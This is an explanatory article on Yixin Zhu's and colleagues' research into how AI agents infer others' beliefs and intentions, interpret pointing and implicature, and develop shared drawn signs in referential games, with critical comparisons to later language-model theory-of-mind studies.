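# Yixin Zhu's research on theory of mind, communication and emergent conventions in AI agents

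## Yixin Zhu's research programme and the ideas it uses

Yixin Zhu is an artificial intelligence researcher at Peking University, where he directs the Cognitive Reasoning (CoRe) Lab. He received his doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2018 under Song-Chun Zhu, who has co-authored many of his later papers. Yixin Zhu describes his aim in his biography as building "interactive AI", meaning systems that combine raw input from cameras and touch sensors with common sense about objects, causes and intentions. Much of his work is about physical reasoning and robotic manipulation. A smaller part is about how one agent (a person, robot or program that perceives and acts) works out what another believes, wants or means, and how two agents without a shared language develop one.

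Most of that smaller part dates from 2020 to 2023. Zhu's *Communication* page lists ten papers, all from 2021 to 2023, and his *Intent* page adds a 2020 paper on robots and false beliefs. The group has since worked mostly on other topics. By July 2026, Zhu's *Publications* page listed 19 entries for 2026, and only one, on how languages build new words out of existing parts, is clearly about communication. Most of the others are about robot touch and grasping, the prediction of moving objects, and experiments on human thinking, and the 2025 list has a similar emphasis. In a separate line of research, Zhu has also worked on measuring the personality of language models.

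All of this is joint work, and the author order gives a rough idea of who did what. Shuwen Qiu is first author of the 2022 paper on agents that learn to communicate by drawing, and Zhu is last, the position usually given in this field to the senior researcher. On the best-known paper, a 2022 study of people and robots in *Science Robotics*, Luyao Yuan is first author and Zhu is eighth of nine. Tao Gao, a cognitive scientist at UCLA, is last author of the papers on pointing. The mix of people matters because the models take most of their ideas from psychology, linguistics and philosophy.

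### The borrowed ideas

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and goals to others and to use them to predict or interpret what they do. The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced a test of this ability in 1983. A child hears a story in which a boy puts chocolate in one cupboard and leaves, and his mother then moves it to another. The child is asked where the boy will look. The correct answer is the first cupboard, because the boy believes the chocolate is still there. Most three-year-olds name the cupboard that now holds it, while older children increasingly answer correctly. The test uses a false belief because when a person's beliefs are true, an observer can predict the person's behaviour from the state of the world alone, so a correct prediction doesn't show whether the observer has thought about beliefs.

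Communication needs more than each side's knowledge of the other. It also needs common ground, the psychologist Herbert Clark's term for knowledge that people share and know they share. Suppose two friends always meet at the same café, and each has read separately that it has closed. Neither knows that the other knows, so "see you at the usual place" could still be misunderstood. Once they have talked about the closure, it is part of their common ground.

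Common ground also lets people say less than they mean. If a customer asks about the coffee and the waiter answers that it is warm, the customer concludes that it is not hot. Hot coffee is also warm, so the answer would be literally true of it, but a waiter who knew the coffee was hot would have said so. The literal meaning of a message is what its words mean on their own, and its pragmatic meaning is what follows from the speaker having chosen it over the alternatives. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences by treating talk as a form of rational action.

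The Rational Speech Act model, which cognitive scientists developed from Grice's idea, expresses the inference as a calculation. Suppose the coffee is equally likely to be hot or only warm.

- A listener who goes only by literal meaning hears "warm" and gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. On hearing "hot", the same listener is certain.
- A speaker chooses words in proportion to how much probability they lead this listener to give to the truth. If the coffee is hot, "warm" scores 1/2 and "hot" scores 1, so the speaker says "warm" one time in three. If it is merely warm, the speaker always says "warm".
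- A listener who reasons about that speaker hears "warm" and weighs 1 (merely warm) against 1/3 (hot). The probability that the coffee is merely warm comes out at 3/4.

Nothing in the definition of "warm" rules out "hot". The listener gets there by thinking about the speaker's choice.

A separate question is why the word "warm" means warm in the first place. When a phone call drops, one person has to ring back and the other has to wait. The rule that the original caller rings back works well, and the opposite rule would work equally well, as long as both people follow the same one. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis of such regularities. People conform because they expect others to, they prefer to conform as long as others do, and a different regularity would have worked too. Lewis also applied this account to signals. From here on, "convention"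 means a stable way of signalling that works because both parties use it, though another would have worked too.

Some signs depend on convention less than others. An icon, such as a drawing of a dog, resembles what it stands for, whereas a symbol, such as the word "dog", does not and is understood only by people who have learned it. An icon can become a symbol. The floppy disk that means "save" on a computer began as a picture of a familiar object, and now even people who have never handled one understand it.

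Researchers use the referential game to study how signs arise. In this game, a sender must get a receiver to pick the right object out of several. For example, asking a guest at a crowded table to pass "the small glass" works only if the other glasses are bigger. When two programs play, their signals mean nothing at first, and they share a reward when the receiver chooses correctly. They can succeed without developing a language that anyone else can follow. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2020) noted in *Dark, Beyond Deep*, a review that sets out the programme's general case, that agents in some experiments had developed signals that only their own group could decipher.

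The programs in these games usually learn by reinforcement learning. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens, and gradually changes how it chooses actions so as to collect more reward. Researchers call the reward that the program can expect from a given situation onwards the "value" of that situation. Zhu and colleagues warn that this is not the same as what a person values.

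Value alignment uses "value" in its ordinary sense. It is the problem of getting a machine to pursue what people actually want. A passenger who tells a taxi driver to hurry does not want the driver to run red lights, even if the passenger never says so. One simple way to represent such wants is as goal weights that add up to 1, say 0.3 for speed and 0.7 for safety. The driver has to estimate the passenger's weights from a few remarks, and the passenger would also like to know the driver's.

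### The case for modelling intent

Zhu and colleagues wrote *Dark, Beyond Deep* mainly for computer vision researchers. They argued that the field had settled into "big data for small tasks", in which researchers collect an enormous set of labelled images and train a network to do one narrow job, such as naming the objects in a picture. One of their illustrations shows a room with a dog, a kettle and a ketchup bottle standing on its cap. People see at once that water is about to come out of the kettle, that somebody turned the bottle over so that gravity would draw the ketchup towards the cap, and that there must be a glass table under the dog, which would otherwise be floating. Zhu and colleagues call such facts "dark" because they are not in the pixels and have to be inferred, as physicists infer dark matter from its effects. They sort these facts into five domains: functionality (what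 things are for), physics, intent, causality and utility (what people prefer). They proposed the reverse approach, "small data for big tasks", in which a single system uses common sense to handle many tasks after little training.

Zhu and colleagues start their argument about intent from the fact that movements are a poor guide to actions. A person reaching for a cup may be about to fill it or clean it, and the reach can look identical in both cases. Very different movements can also serve the same purpose. A system that has only learned to label movements will therefore miss what people are doing. Humans seem to recognize purposes very early. Zhu and colleagues review studies in which infants treat reaching as directed at a goal by six months, and at eighteen months can copy what an adult was trying to do even after seeing only failed attempts.

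How could a machine do the same? The answer the group favours is inverse planning. A planner starts from a goal and works out sensible actions; an observer runs this backwards, asking which goal would have made the observed actions sensible. In probabilities,

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

The probability of each goal, given a person's actions, is proportional to how well the goal explains them multiplied by how plausible the goal was beforehand. One of the review's examples, by Dan Xie, Song-Chun Zhu and others, uses surveillance video of a courtyard. The resolution is too low to show a food truck or a vending machine clearly. But hungry people walk to the truck by the shortest clear path and thirsty people walk to the machine, so the program can infer from their tracks both where the objects are and what the walkers want.

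All of this depends on people acting more or less efficiently. Zhu and colleagues state that they assume near-optimal choices and no deception or pretence. They cite in support an experiment by Tao Gao and others, which also shows what happens when the assumption fails. Participants controlled a "sheep" on a screen and had to spot a hidden "wolf" and keep away from it for 20 seconds. They coped well with a wolf that headed straight for them. The most dangerous wolf strayed moderately from the direct line, because it still closed in fairly fast but no longer looked like a pursuer. A program built to assume efficient behaviour should be open to the same trick, and it will also misinterpret the actions of people who are merely clumsy or undecided.

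Zhu and colleagues point out that an observer can construct a utility function, a ranking of outcomes by preference, from a person's choices, even if the person could not state it. They add that this function explains how people do choose, not how they should. This limits what a program can learn about preferences from choices, which complicates value alignment because people often choose things they would rather not have chosen.

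*Dark, Beyond Deep* covers communication in much less depth. Its five domains describe a single agent looking at the world, and it lists interaction between agents among the problems still to be solved. In 2022 Lifeng Fan, Manjie Xu, Zhihao Cao, Yixin Zhu and Song-Chun Zhu reviewed the social side in *Artificial Social Intelligence: A Comparative and Holistic View*. They define social intelligence as the ability to sense social events, infer the goals and intents of others, and facilitate social interaction. Part of the comparison is with other primates. They write that social rather than physical cognition distinguishes humans from their closest relatives, and they expect artificial social intelligence to be crucial to the future of AI.

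The evidence for the comparison is decent. Esther Herrmann and colleagues reported in 2007 that two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on tests of physical problems and much better on social ones. The difference may be one of degree, though, since *Dark, Beyond Deep* itself describes chimpanzees that helped a partner find hidden tools, which the pair then used together to get fruit. The inference from apes to machines is weak, because knowing that social skills set humans apart in evolution doesn't let us predict the order in which a machine will acquire its abilities, or whether it needs a separate component for each.

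### How the diagnosis has aged

The complaint about narrow systems was fair in 2020, and others shared it. Brachman and Levesque (2021) wrote in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* that arguably no AI system with a serious amount of general common sense had ever emerged. General-purpose models have since made the complaint about narrowness outdated. One model can now describe a photograph, explain why the ketchup bottle is upside down, plan a meal and write a program, and it can often learn a new task from a few examples.

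That success came from a different approach than the one Zhu and colleagues recommended. Their slogan contrasted big data for small tasks with small data for big tasks, but what succeeded was even bigger data for big tasks. Their own demonstrations were mostly separate programs for choosing tools, judging chairs and following people's gaze. They made a good case that each kind of knowledge is useful, but they did not show that a single system could acquire every kind from little data. People still learn from far less data than the large models need.

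The 2020 review reported that neural networks failed to learn mathematical reasoning on a set of visual arithmetic puzzles, and suggested combining such networks with classical search. In 2026 Zhu co-authored a paper on a system that uses guided tree search to both propose and solve olympiad geometry problems.

The physical part of the diagnosis has lasted better, at least by the group's own account. Abstracts on Zhu's publication list for 2026 still call predicting physical dynamics from raw visual data a major challenge. They also describe handling articulated objects, such as doors and drawers, in human environments as a fundamental challenge for robots. Another 2026 paper reports that language models struggle to set aside a learned association, such as that lava is dangerous, when a situation follows different rules.

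In *Unleashing Artificial Social Intelligence* (June 2023), the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, where several of Zhu's co-authors work, still described social intelligence as difficult to implement. *Evaluating and Modeling Social Intelligence* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which Zhu co-wrote, compared people with the GPT models of the time. It scored social reasoning by order, which is roughly the number of minds nested inside one another. Thinking about what you want is order 1, and thinking about what you think I want is order 2. People reached order 2 or above, while the models stayed at order 0 and tended to rely on pattern-recognition shortcuts.

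Those models are long out of date, so the result should not be taken to describe current ones. In *SocialEval*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues already describe language models' social intelligence as "promising". But better scores are hard to combine into an overall judgment, because existing evaluations are fragmented. According to *SocialArena* (2026), each typically covers one or a few abilities, such as false-belief reasoning or intention inference. *The Social Gaze of LLMs* (2025), a literature review, also finds that social intelligence in AI is defined inconsistently. A model may pass a false-belief test about moved chocolate and still misjudge what a particular user has seen.

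Language models weaken one reading of the programme, that a machine needs a purpose-built model of other minds to reason about them at all. They learn some social inference from text, much of which is about what people think and want. The better argument for purpose-built models is that researchers can check them. In the models that Zhu and his co-authors built between 2020 and 2022, a researcher can often look up which belief or goal the program has attributed to whom, and with what probability. This is much harder with a large language model.

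## How a machine infers what others believe and mean

Readers of a false-belief story learn from the text who was in the room when the chocolate moved, but a robot has to work this out from camera footage, where it loses track of small objects and confuses identical ones. Zhu and his co-authors built two systems that infer people's beliefs from video. They then studied gestures and remarks, which people use to change what others believe.

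### Beliefs about where things are

In *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2020) treated each of several cameras as a robot. (Tao Yuan led this work; Luyao Yuan led the later study in *Science Robotics*.) For each camera, the program records which people and objects are in view and who is holding what. It merges these records into a joint record of the scene and keeps a separate record of each person's beliefs. It updates the belief records using the rule that a person believes things are still where they were when the robot last saw that person in that area.

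In one test video, a person puts a pot of instant noodles in a microwave and leaves. A second person swaps it for an identical one and leaves too. The program tracks the original pot out of the microwave, but its record of the first person's beliefs still has the pot inside. When the first person returns, the program has to work out where that person thinks the noodles are. It picks the matching object nearest to the believed location, which is the second pot. This is correct because the person can't tell the pots apart. In another version, the second pot is a different colour, and the program correctly predicts that the person will not be fooled.

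The program answered 81% of 200 belief questions correctly in scenes where three people moved 12 to 16 cups in front of four cameras. In simpler scenes with one camera, it answered 94% of 100 questions correctly and did almost equally well on true and false beliefs. Yuan and colleagues compared it only with random guessing among suitable objects, which scored 39% and 46% respectively, so the results show that the method works on these scenes but not whether it beats any serious alternative.

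A weakness of the updating rule is that it depends on when the robot saw the person rather than on what the person saw. If someone stands in the room with their back turned, the rule treats them as having seen everything.

Fan, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Triadic Belief Dynamics in Nonverbal Communication from Videos*, based belief updates on attention instead. They filmed pairs of people and estimated where each was looking. Their program divides a video into stretches in which the two do not communicate, one follows the other's attention, or both attend to the same thing and know it. It uses these stretches to predict whose beliefs change.

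The program tracks what Fan and colleagues call "five minds": what A believes, what B believes, what A thinks B believes, what B thinks A believes, and a "common mind" that holds what the two openly share. The common mind, a version of common ground, lets the program avoid an endless series of nested beliefs (I know that you know that I know), which people seldom follow beyond the first level or two. Each mind lists objects and their properties, such as location. From one moment to the next, a belief can appear, change, disappear or stay the same.

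In one of the videos, A puts a teddy bear on a desk and leaves the room, and B hides it in a bag. B now believes the bear is in the bag and that A thinks it is on the desk. A's beliefs have not changed. When A comes back and finds the desk empty, A no longer has a belief about where the bear is. B then spreads both hands, pretending to be puzzled too. The program can represent the difference in beliefs that makes this trick possible, but not the pretence itself, because the minds it models contain only objects and their properties.

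The dataset has 88 videos, about 73 minutes in all. Forty include a false belief about an object, and 13 include a false belief about someone else's belief. Fan and colleagues scored predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted changes that were right with the share of real changes the program found, and has a maximum of 1. Their program averaged 0.375, compared with 0.244 for the best neural-network baseline and 0.102 for chance.

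These baselines were weak. About 99% of the labels are "no change", and the average weights all four kinds of label equally, so a program that always answered "no change" would score about 0.25. The real improvement is therefore from 0.25 to 0.375. The model scored only 0.299 on the common mind, its most original part. Fan and colleagues also used the predicted belief changes to choose still frames that summarize a video, and 33 viewers preferred these to the frames chosen by three existing methods.

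### What a pointing finger means

Wittgenstein asked readers to point to a piece of paper, then to its shape, then to its colour. The gesture looks the same each time. Even when it is clear what someone is pointing at, it may not be clear what to do about it. In *Individual vs. Joint Perception*, Jiang, Stacy and colleagues (2021) describe a young hunter who notices a broken stick and thinks nothing of it. When an older hunter points to the same stick, the young one realizes that their prey has passed that way. The young hunter learns nothing new about the stick from the gesture except that someone helpful thought it worth pointing out.

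Jiang and colleagues turned this into a calculation using an idea from Adam Smith. Suppose your friend is looking forward to singing in a talent show, but you know they sing badly. You use your friend's beliefs to predict what they will do, but your own to judge how it will turn out. Children help others in this way. In one experiment, children knew that chocolate would make another child sick, and most gave that child fruit snacks even though the child preferred chocolate.

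In the model, the value of a point is

value = U(b′) − U(b),

where b is the receiver's belief without the point and b′ is the receiver's belief after it. U is how well the receiver will do by acting on a belief, judged by what the pointer knows. Suppose a hunter is about to shoot upwards at a monster that the guide knows is to the right. A hit earns 100 and a miss loses 100. If a point would make the hunter shoot right instead, it is worth 200. If the hunter was going to shoot right anyway, it is worth nothing. This is how the model defines relevance: a point is relevant to the extent that it improves what the receiver does.

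The guide is more likely to point when the value is high. The hunter knows this and reasons backwards:

P(situation | point) ∝ P(point | situation) × P(situation).

This is how the listener reasoned in the warm coffee example, except that the guide chooses a signal based on how much it will help rather than how much information it gives the listener.

Jiang and colleagues tested the model in a small computer game. A monster hides in one of three squares, and a hunter with one arrow moves around sniffing for it. The hunter notices a smell 85% of the time in a square near the monster and 15% of the time elsewhere. A guide knows where the monster is but can only choose whether to point to a smell the hunter has already noticed. A helpful guide has reason not to point to a false alarm, so both pointing and not pointing can inform the hunter.

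Hunters that reasoned about the guide's intentions earned more than both those that ignored the guide and those that treated each pointing gesture as a second whiff of the same smell. The benefit therefore did not come just from counting the evidence twice. Jiang and colleagues also report that the advantage disappeared when the penalty for moving was very low or very high, which they take as evidence that pointing helps only when there is something to help with. This evidence is weaker because, although the differences were not statistically significant at either extreme, the direct test of whether the advantage varied with the penalty was not significant either.

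The guide and the hunter were both programs, and the guide chose its points with the same model that the hunter used to interpret them. The experiment therefore shows that two matching programs can convey a lot with a very limited signal, but not that people point this way. In 2022 much the same team developed the definition of relevance further in *What Is the Point?*, and again found that a receiver does better by assuming that the helper is trying to be as helpful as possible.

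Other 2021 papers that Zhu co-wrote deal with implied meaning and gestures. GRICE, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, is a set of computer-generated dialogues in which the answers imply more than they state. If someone asks whether the bank and the bakery are open and hears "the bakery is", the bank is probably shut. The systems tested did much worse than people, but improved when the researchers added a component that explicitly worked out the implied meaning. YouRefIt is a collection of videos in which people refer to objects in a room by speaking and pointing. Gestures mattered about as much as words for finding the right object.

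In the third project, researchers trained agents to find objects in simulated rooms while a person guided them with gestures. Without being told what any gesture meant, the agents learned to use the gestures through reinforcement learning, and this helped them find objects more successfully. The agents had no explicit model of what the person believed or wanted.

### Whether machines still need hand-built models of minds

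The gesture-following agents are one example of a wider pattern, in which experience can replace reasoning about minds as long as the situation is familiar. In *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025) describe a program that learned a negotiation game from records of human play and did about as well as an earlier program that reasoned explicitly about its opponent. They argue that people, too, rely mostly on habit. For example, someone asked by a colleague to open a window gets up without thinking, and wonders about the colleague's motives only after noticing that the colleague is sitting closer to it.

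Language models have far more experience to draw on, and researchers disagree about what they have learned from it. In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared people and GPT models on two puzzles set on a small grid. In one, the solver watches someone walk between food trucks and works out which they prefer. In the other, the solver chooses a route that will quickly show an observer where the walker is heading. On the food-truck puzzle, GPT-4 named the walker's favourite truck 72% of the time without a worked example, and people given the puzzle as text did so 75% of the time. GPT-4 did much worse than people at giving the full order of preference (21% against 48%). With one worked example, GPT-4 did better than people at naming the favourite (91% against 84%) but still did worse on the full order (41% against 64%).

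Other tests from the same period gave very different results. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, cite one study in which GPT-4 solved 75% of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds, and another in which it did better than people on sixth-order reasoning. They also cite studies in which trivial changes to a story made models fail. Hu and colleagues think researchers who disagree about theory of mind in these models are often answering different questions, with some asking whether a model gives the same answers as people and others asking whether it reaches them in the same way. For example, a program that looks up every product in a table can give correct answers without multiplying as people do.

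In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested how a model reaches its answers. They reasoned that a model with a real theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions should apply it consistently when the details of a story change, and should be able to infer the beliefs and desires behind an action.

In Muchovej and colleagues' first set of stories, a character stands next to a box, with a basket about 50 steps away. The story says what fruit the character likes and expects to find in each. GPT-4o's predictions about which container the character would open agreed best with a model of human reasoning that takes account of beliefs, desires and effort. The researchers then turned the containers into film screenings, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and the fruit into film genres. The logic was the same, but GPT-4o's predictions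 in the two settings correlated at only 0.48. The correlation was 0.78 when it had to infer what the character believed and 0.18 when it had to infer what the character liked. Even within one setting, the beliefs and desires that GPT-4o inferred from an action did not reliably lead it to predict that action.

The last result is the strongest, because it compares the model only with itself. The comparison between settings is more open to dispute, because someone might walk 50 steps to avoid a fruit they dislike but sit through a film they dislike rather than wait another 85 minutes. Muchovej and colleagues expected correlations close to 1, but they report no human results on these tests, so it isn't clear how consistent people would be.

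They also tested only one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and its failure is poor evidence about current models. They expect other language models to behave similarly but leave the question open. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2025) first presented the work at a workshop as *Large Language Models Lack Core Features of Theory of Mind*, and the later title is more accurate.

In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Wang Bill Zhu (not Yixin Zhu) and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and the somewhat newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. They suspected that models often fail because they lose track of events, not because they cannot reason about beliefs. In their system, a language model translates a story into a list of simple actions, such as moving, opening a container or telling someone something. An ordinary program then works out what follows from each action, including who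 has seen or heard what. The language model uses this record to answer the question.

The help made a large difference:

| Test | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tracker | Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with tracker | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household activities (MMToM-QA) | 61% | 88% | 69% | 91% | 83% |
| Several people acting and talking (MuMa-ToM) | 42% | 89% | 59% | 89% | 94% |

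Yi and colleagues conclude that these tests mainly measure whether a model can keep track of a story. But keeping track of who has seen what is also most of what Yuan and colleagues' 2020 system did, and a large part of solving the chocolate story. The same results can therefore support the opposite conclusion, that a hand-built model of what people know still helped a strong language model in 2025. The rules for how actions change the world also mattered. When GPT-4o had to write its own, it scored 75% on the household test instead of 88%.

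Desires also appear harder to infer than beliefs. Without the tracker, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 93% of the belief questions on the household test but only 52% of the goal questions. GPT-4o had the same difficulty with desires in the experiment by Muchovej and colleagues. Some of this difficulty remained even when the tracker had recorded events correctly. In one story, a character opened a microwave, saw some chips and left them there, but the model concluded that the character had been looking for chips.

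Hand-built models can represent only what someone decided in advance to include. The rules Yi and colleagues wrote, for example, cover seven actions and don't include pretending to be puzzled about a teddy bear. Some researchers now use language models to fill this gap. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model suggests what a person might believe, want or do, and inverse planning works out which suggestion best explains the person's behaviour. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) combines the two in a similar way to infer people's relationships from how they treat each other. The 2025 system helped smaller language models most, so the benefit of adding explicit inverse planning may shrink as language models improve.

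## How two drawing agents develop shared signs

A pointing finger helps only if both people already know that it directs attention. People who have no shared signs have to create them, and psychologists use drawing games to study how. Simon Garrod, Nicolas Fay and colleagues had pairs repeatedly play a version of Pictionary with the same items, without speech, letters or numbers. As *The Cultural Evolution of Human Communication Systems in Different Sized Populations* describes, the first drawing of "theatre" showed a stage, curtains, actors and an audience. By the sixth game, it had shrunk to a line and two circles.

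Drawings seem to become simpler and more symbolic only when people play together. *Can iterated learning explain the emergence of graphical symbols?* (2012) compared pairs who played together with people in a chain, who each saw only the previous person's finished drawings before making their own. The drawings in the chains did not systematically become simpler or more symbolic. *Style of pictorial representation is shaped by intergroup contact*, a study of small groups, describes final drawings so bare that outsiders are likely to misread them.

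In *Visual resemblance and interaction history jointly constrain pictorial meaning*, Hawkins, Sano and colleagues (2023) found that pairs became more efficient in a way that neither practice nor resemblance alone could explain. They also found that the pairs' simplified drawings still kept the features that identified the object. A sparse drawing of a bird with an unusually long beak, for example, should keep the beak.

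In *Emergent Graphical Conventions in a Visual Communication Game*, Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2022) used two programs to try to reproduce the change from detailed drawings to sparse ones.

### A round of the game

The sender gets a photo of, say, a rabbit. The receiver gets three photos, one of which shows a rabbit. Neither can see the other's photos, and they share only a canvas, which starts blank. At each step the sender adds five strokes, and the receiver either picks a photo or waits for more. A round has at most seven steps. Both agents earn 1 if the receiver picks correctly and lose 1 if it picks wrongly, but each step of waiting multiplies the reward or penalty by 0.85.

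Qiu and colleagues trained the sender on an existing collection of sketches before the first game, and gave it a component that reduces a photo to its main edges. The receiver compares the updated canvas with the three photos and with the canvas before the latest strokes. It then computes four probabilities, one for each photo and one for waiting.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the sender would receive only a score for each round. The canvas here is differentiable, so the training program can calculate how a slight shift in a stroke would change the picture and, in turn, the receiver's probabilities. This gives the sender a direction in which to move each stroke as well as a score.

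Both agents learn by increasing the same quantity, the reward they can expect from the current state of the game. Leaving out the technical detail in Qiu and colleagues' supplementary materials, it is

V(now) = P(right photo) − P(wrong photo) + 0.85 × P(wait) × V(next step).

A separate network learns to estimate V(next step) from the sender's photo, all the receiver's photos, and the canvas before and after the latest strokes. The estimate helps to train both players, but each must act with only part of this information.

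### Why the drawings get shorter

Suppose, using made-up accuracies, that early in training the receiver would be right 80% of the time after the first five strokes. Answering then is worth 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. If two more steps of drawing would raise its accuracy to 98%, waiting is worth (0.98 − 0.02) × 0.85² = 0.69, so it should wait.

As training goes on, the receiver gets better at recognizing the first few strokes, and the sender gets better at putting the most useful ones first. Once the receiver can answer with 95% accuracy after the first step, answering immediately is worth 0.90. Waiting one more step would be worth only 0.85, even if the answer were then certain to be correct, so the agents gain nothing by continuing the drawing.

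Qiu and colleagues trained the agents on 30 categories, including rabbit, guitar and pizza, and held back 10 others, including elephant, violin and swan. They repeated the training from five different random starting points. By the end, the receiver was right 98.07% of the time on the training photos. It took an average of 1.03 steps, which means it almost always answered after the first five strokes.

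The sketches on Qiu and colleagues' project page show how those strokes changed over 30,000 rounds of training. The early rabbits show the animal from various angles, while the later ones all emphasize a long ear. Giraffes are reduced to a neck. Other signs are harder to guess. Drawings of horses all end up with three vertical lines, and drawings of pigs with a single line on the right.

To find out what drove the change, Qiu and colleagues compared this "complete" version of the game with four others:

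| Setting | What is different | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The receiver can answer early, and both agents learn | Short drawings with consistent features for each category |
| Max-step | The receiver has to wait for all seven steps | Successful communication, but heavy drawings, with new strokes placed near old ones |
| Sender-fixed | The sender does not learn | Successful communication with fewer and fewer strokes, but in the same style |
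| One-step | The sender has only one step to draw | No successful communication, and drawings that changed wildly |
| Retrieve | The drawings do not evolve | Successful communication (a baseline for comparison) |

Agents in the complete setting eventually need little more than one step to communicate, but agents restricted to one step from the start never learn to communicate successfully. Long drawings seem to be necessary at first because they let the receiver succeed often enough to learn what the early strokes mean. When the sender is fixed, the receiver can still learn to answer sooner, but the drawings don't change, so the new style depends on the sender learning too.

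### Three ways to describe a sign

Qiu and colleagues measured three properties of the drawings. One was iconicity, or resemblance to the object. They tested it indirectly, by checking whether the agents could communicate about photos they had not trained on, since a drawing that resembles its object should still work when the agents have no convention for it. Accuracy was 70.37% on new photos of familiar categories and 39.40% on new categories, the latter after an average of 3.76 steps, or about 19 strokes.

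They conclude that the agents can switch between conventional signs for familiar things and iconic drawings for unfamiliar ones. The evidence for the second claim is weak. They give the chance level as 25%, which is right for a single step, where a receiver acting at random is equally likely to pick any of the three photos or wait. But a receiver that waits can still choose later, so over seven steps random play would end in the right answer about a third of the time. The agents' 39.40% is not much better than that.

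The extra steps may also have another explanation. At 39.40% accuracy, the agents lose more rounds than they win, and waiting shrinks the penalty as well as the reward. A receiver that will probably lose should therefore wait even if the extra strokes add no useful information.

Symbolicity is how reliably drawings of different categories can be told apart, even by an observer new to them. To measure it, Qiu and colleagues further trained VGG16, an image-recognition network, on the agents' final sketches and tested how often it named the right category. It did best with sketches from the complete setting, which suggests that the agents drew each category consistently. But because the network learned the signs from labelled examples, a single line on the right would score well as long as it always meant "pig", even if nobody seeing it for the first time could guess its meaning.

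Semanticity is the degree to which things with similar meanings have similar drawings. A drawing of a cow, for example, should be more like a drawing of a deer than one of a guitar. Qiu and colleagues calculated the distance between each pair of categories in word2vec, a program that places words used in similar contexts near each other. They then checked how well these distances correlated with the distances between VGG16's representations of the sketches.

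Qiu and colleagues write that semanticity is better preserved in the complete setting than in the baseline with unevolved drawings, and their conference poster also describes it as "better retained". But in the October 2022 version of the preprint, the correlation is 0.43 for the complete setting and 0.55 for the baseline. The supplement does not explain the mismatch, though it shows that sketches from the complete setting form clearer groups than those from the max-step, sender-fixed and one-step settings. The correlations suggest that the evolved drawings kept some of the relations between categories and lost others, as one might expect when most of their detail is removed.

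Qiu and colleagues report no test in which people tried to read the sketches, which is a serious gap. In a similar drawing game, described in *Learning to Draw*, Mihai and Hare (2021) trained a sender to draw a photo with 20 straight lines so that a receiver could pick out the photo. The receiver was right every time in a test with ten photos. Six people shown the same kind of sketches were right 8.3% of the time, slightly below the 10% expected by chance.

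Mihai and Hare then added a second training goal, a "perceptual loss" that penalized a sketch when it and the photo produced different patterns inside an image-recognition network. People's accuracy rose to 38.3%, and they picked a photo of the right kind of object 55.6% of the time. The receiver's accuracy fell only to 93.3%. Six people are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference is large. The edge-finding component and the training on human sketches may have made Qiu and colleagues' drawings more readable in a similar way. People seem likely to recognize the ears and antlers in those drawings, but not the line that stands for a pig.

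### Signs without theory of mind

Training fits each agent to the other's habits, but neither has an explicit model of the other's mind. The sender chooses its strokes based on its own photo and the canvas, and the receiver assigns probabilities to photos, not to the sender's beliefs or intentions.

In the human game, both players saw the same four objects, taken from a set of eight similar ones, according to *Visual resemblance and communicative context constrain the emergence of graphical conventions* (2021), an earlier version of the paper by Hawkins and colleagues. A person drawing one of four birds could think about what would separate it from the other three. Qiu and colleagues' sender, however, never sees the alternatives, so it can only learn which features work well on average.

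Qiu and colleagues fairly describe their results as consistent with studies of human drawing, but similar outcomes can have different causes. The agents' drawings get shorter over thousands of rounds because the researchers penalised every step. People simplified their drawing of a theatre in six games. Two people can remember the last theatre they drew and know that the other remembers it too, so a line and two circles can work as a reminder. The agents have no equivalent of that shared memory of a particular drawing.

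Spiegel, Gelfond and Konidaris (2025), in *Visual Theory of Mind Enables the Invention of Proto-Writing*, criticize both earlier projects for methods that make it hard to draw conclusions about people. They object that Mihai and Hare let error signals pass directly from one agent into the other, although the agents are supposed to be separate individuals. The same objection applies to Qiu and colleagues' differentiable canvas. They also object that Qiu and colleagues' sender had trained on existing sketches and had a component designed to find edges, because a study of how pictures came to have meaning should not start with an agent that can already draw.

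In Spiegel and colleagues' simulations, agents first learn to respond correctly to images from their surroundings, and then begin to see one another's drawings, which consist of a few curves. Each agent learns from its own rewards. In the first set of experiments, the images were handwritten digits and the agents had no model of one another. When senders gained by tricking receivers, the receivers became harder to fool and the drawings turned into convincing copies of digits. When both sides gained from success, recognizable drawings gave way to abstract marks. Icons became symbols here too, without any theory of mind, which supports Qiu and colleagues' main result by a different method.

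The agents had much more trouble when Spiegel and colleagues replaced the digits with photos of things such as palm trees, spiders and rockets. Three curves cannot produce a convincing photo of a palm tree, so an agent that responds only to realistic images has no reason to react. Spiegel and colleagues' solution is "visual theory of mind", in which each agent thinks about how a drawing will look to the other. The sender prefers drawings according to

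P(drawing | object) ∝ recognition as that object ÷ total recognition as anything else.

The receiver reasons backwards from the drawing to the object, much as the listener in the coffee example reasons from "warm" to "not hot". It also corrects for the limits of the medium. Early scribbles tend to look like spiders whatever the sender meant, so the receiver becomes less likely to guess "spider" and more likely to guess "palm tree". Neither agent can inspect the other's visual system, so each uses its own as a stand-in.

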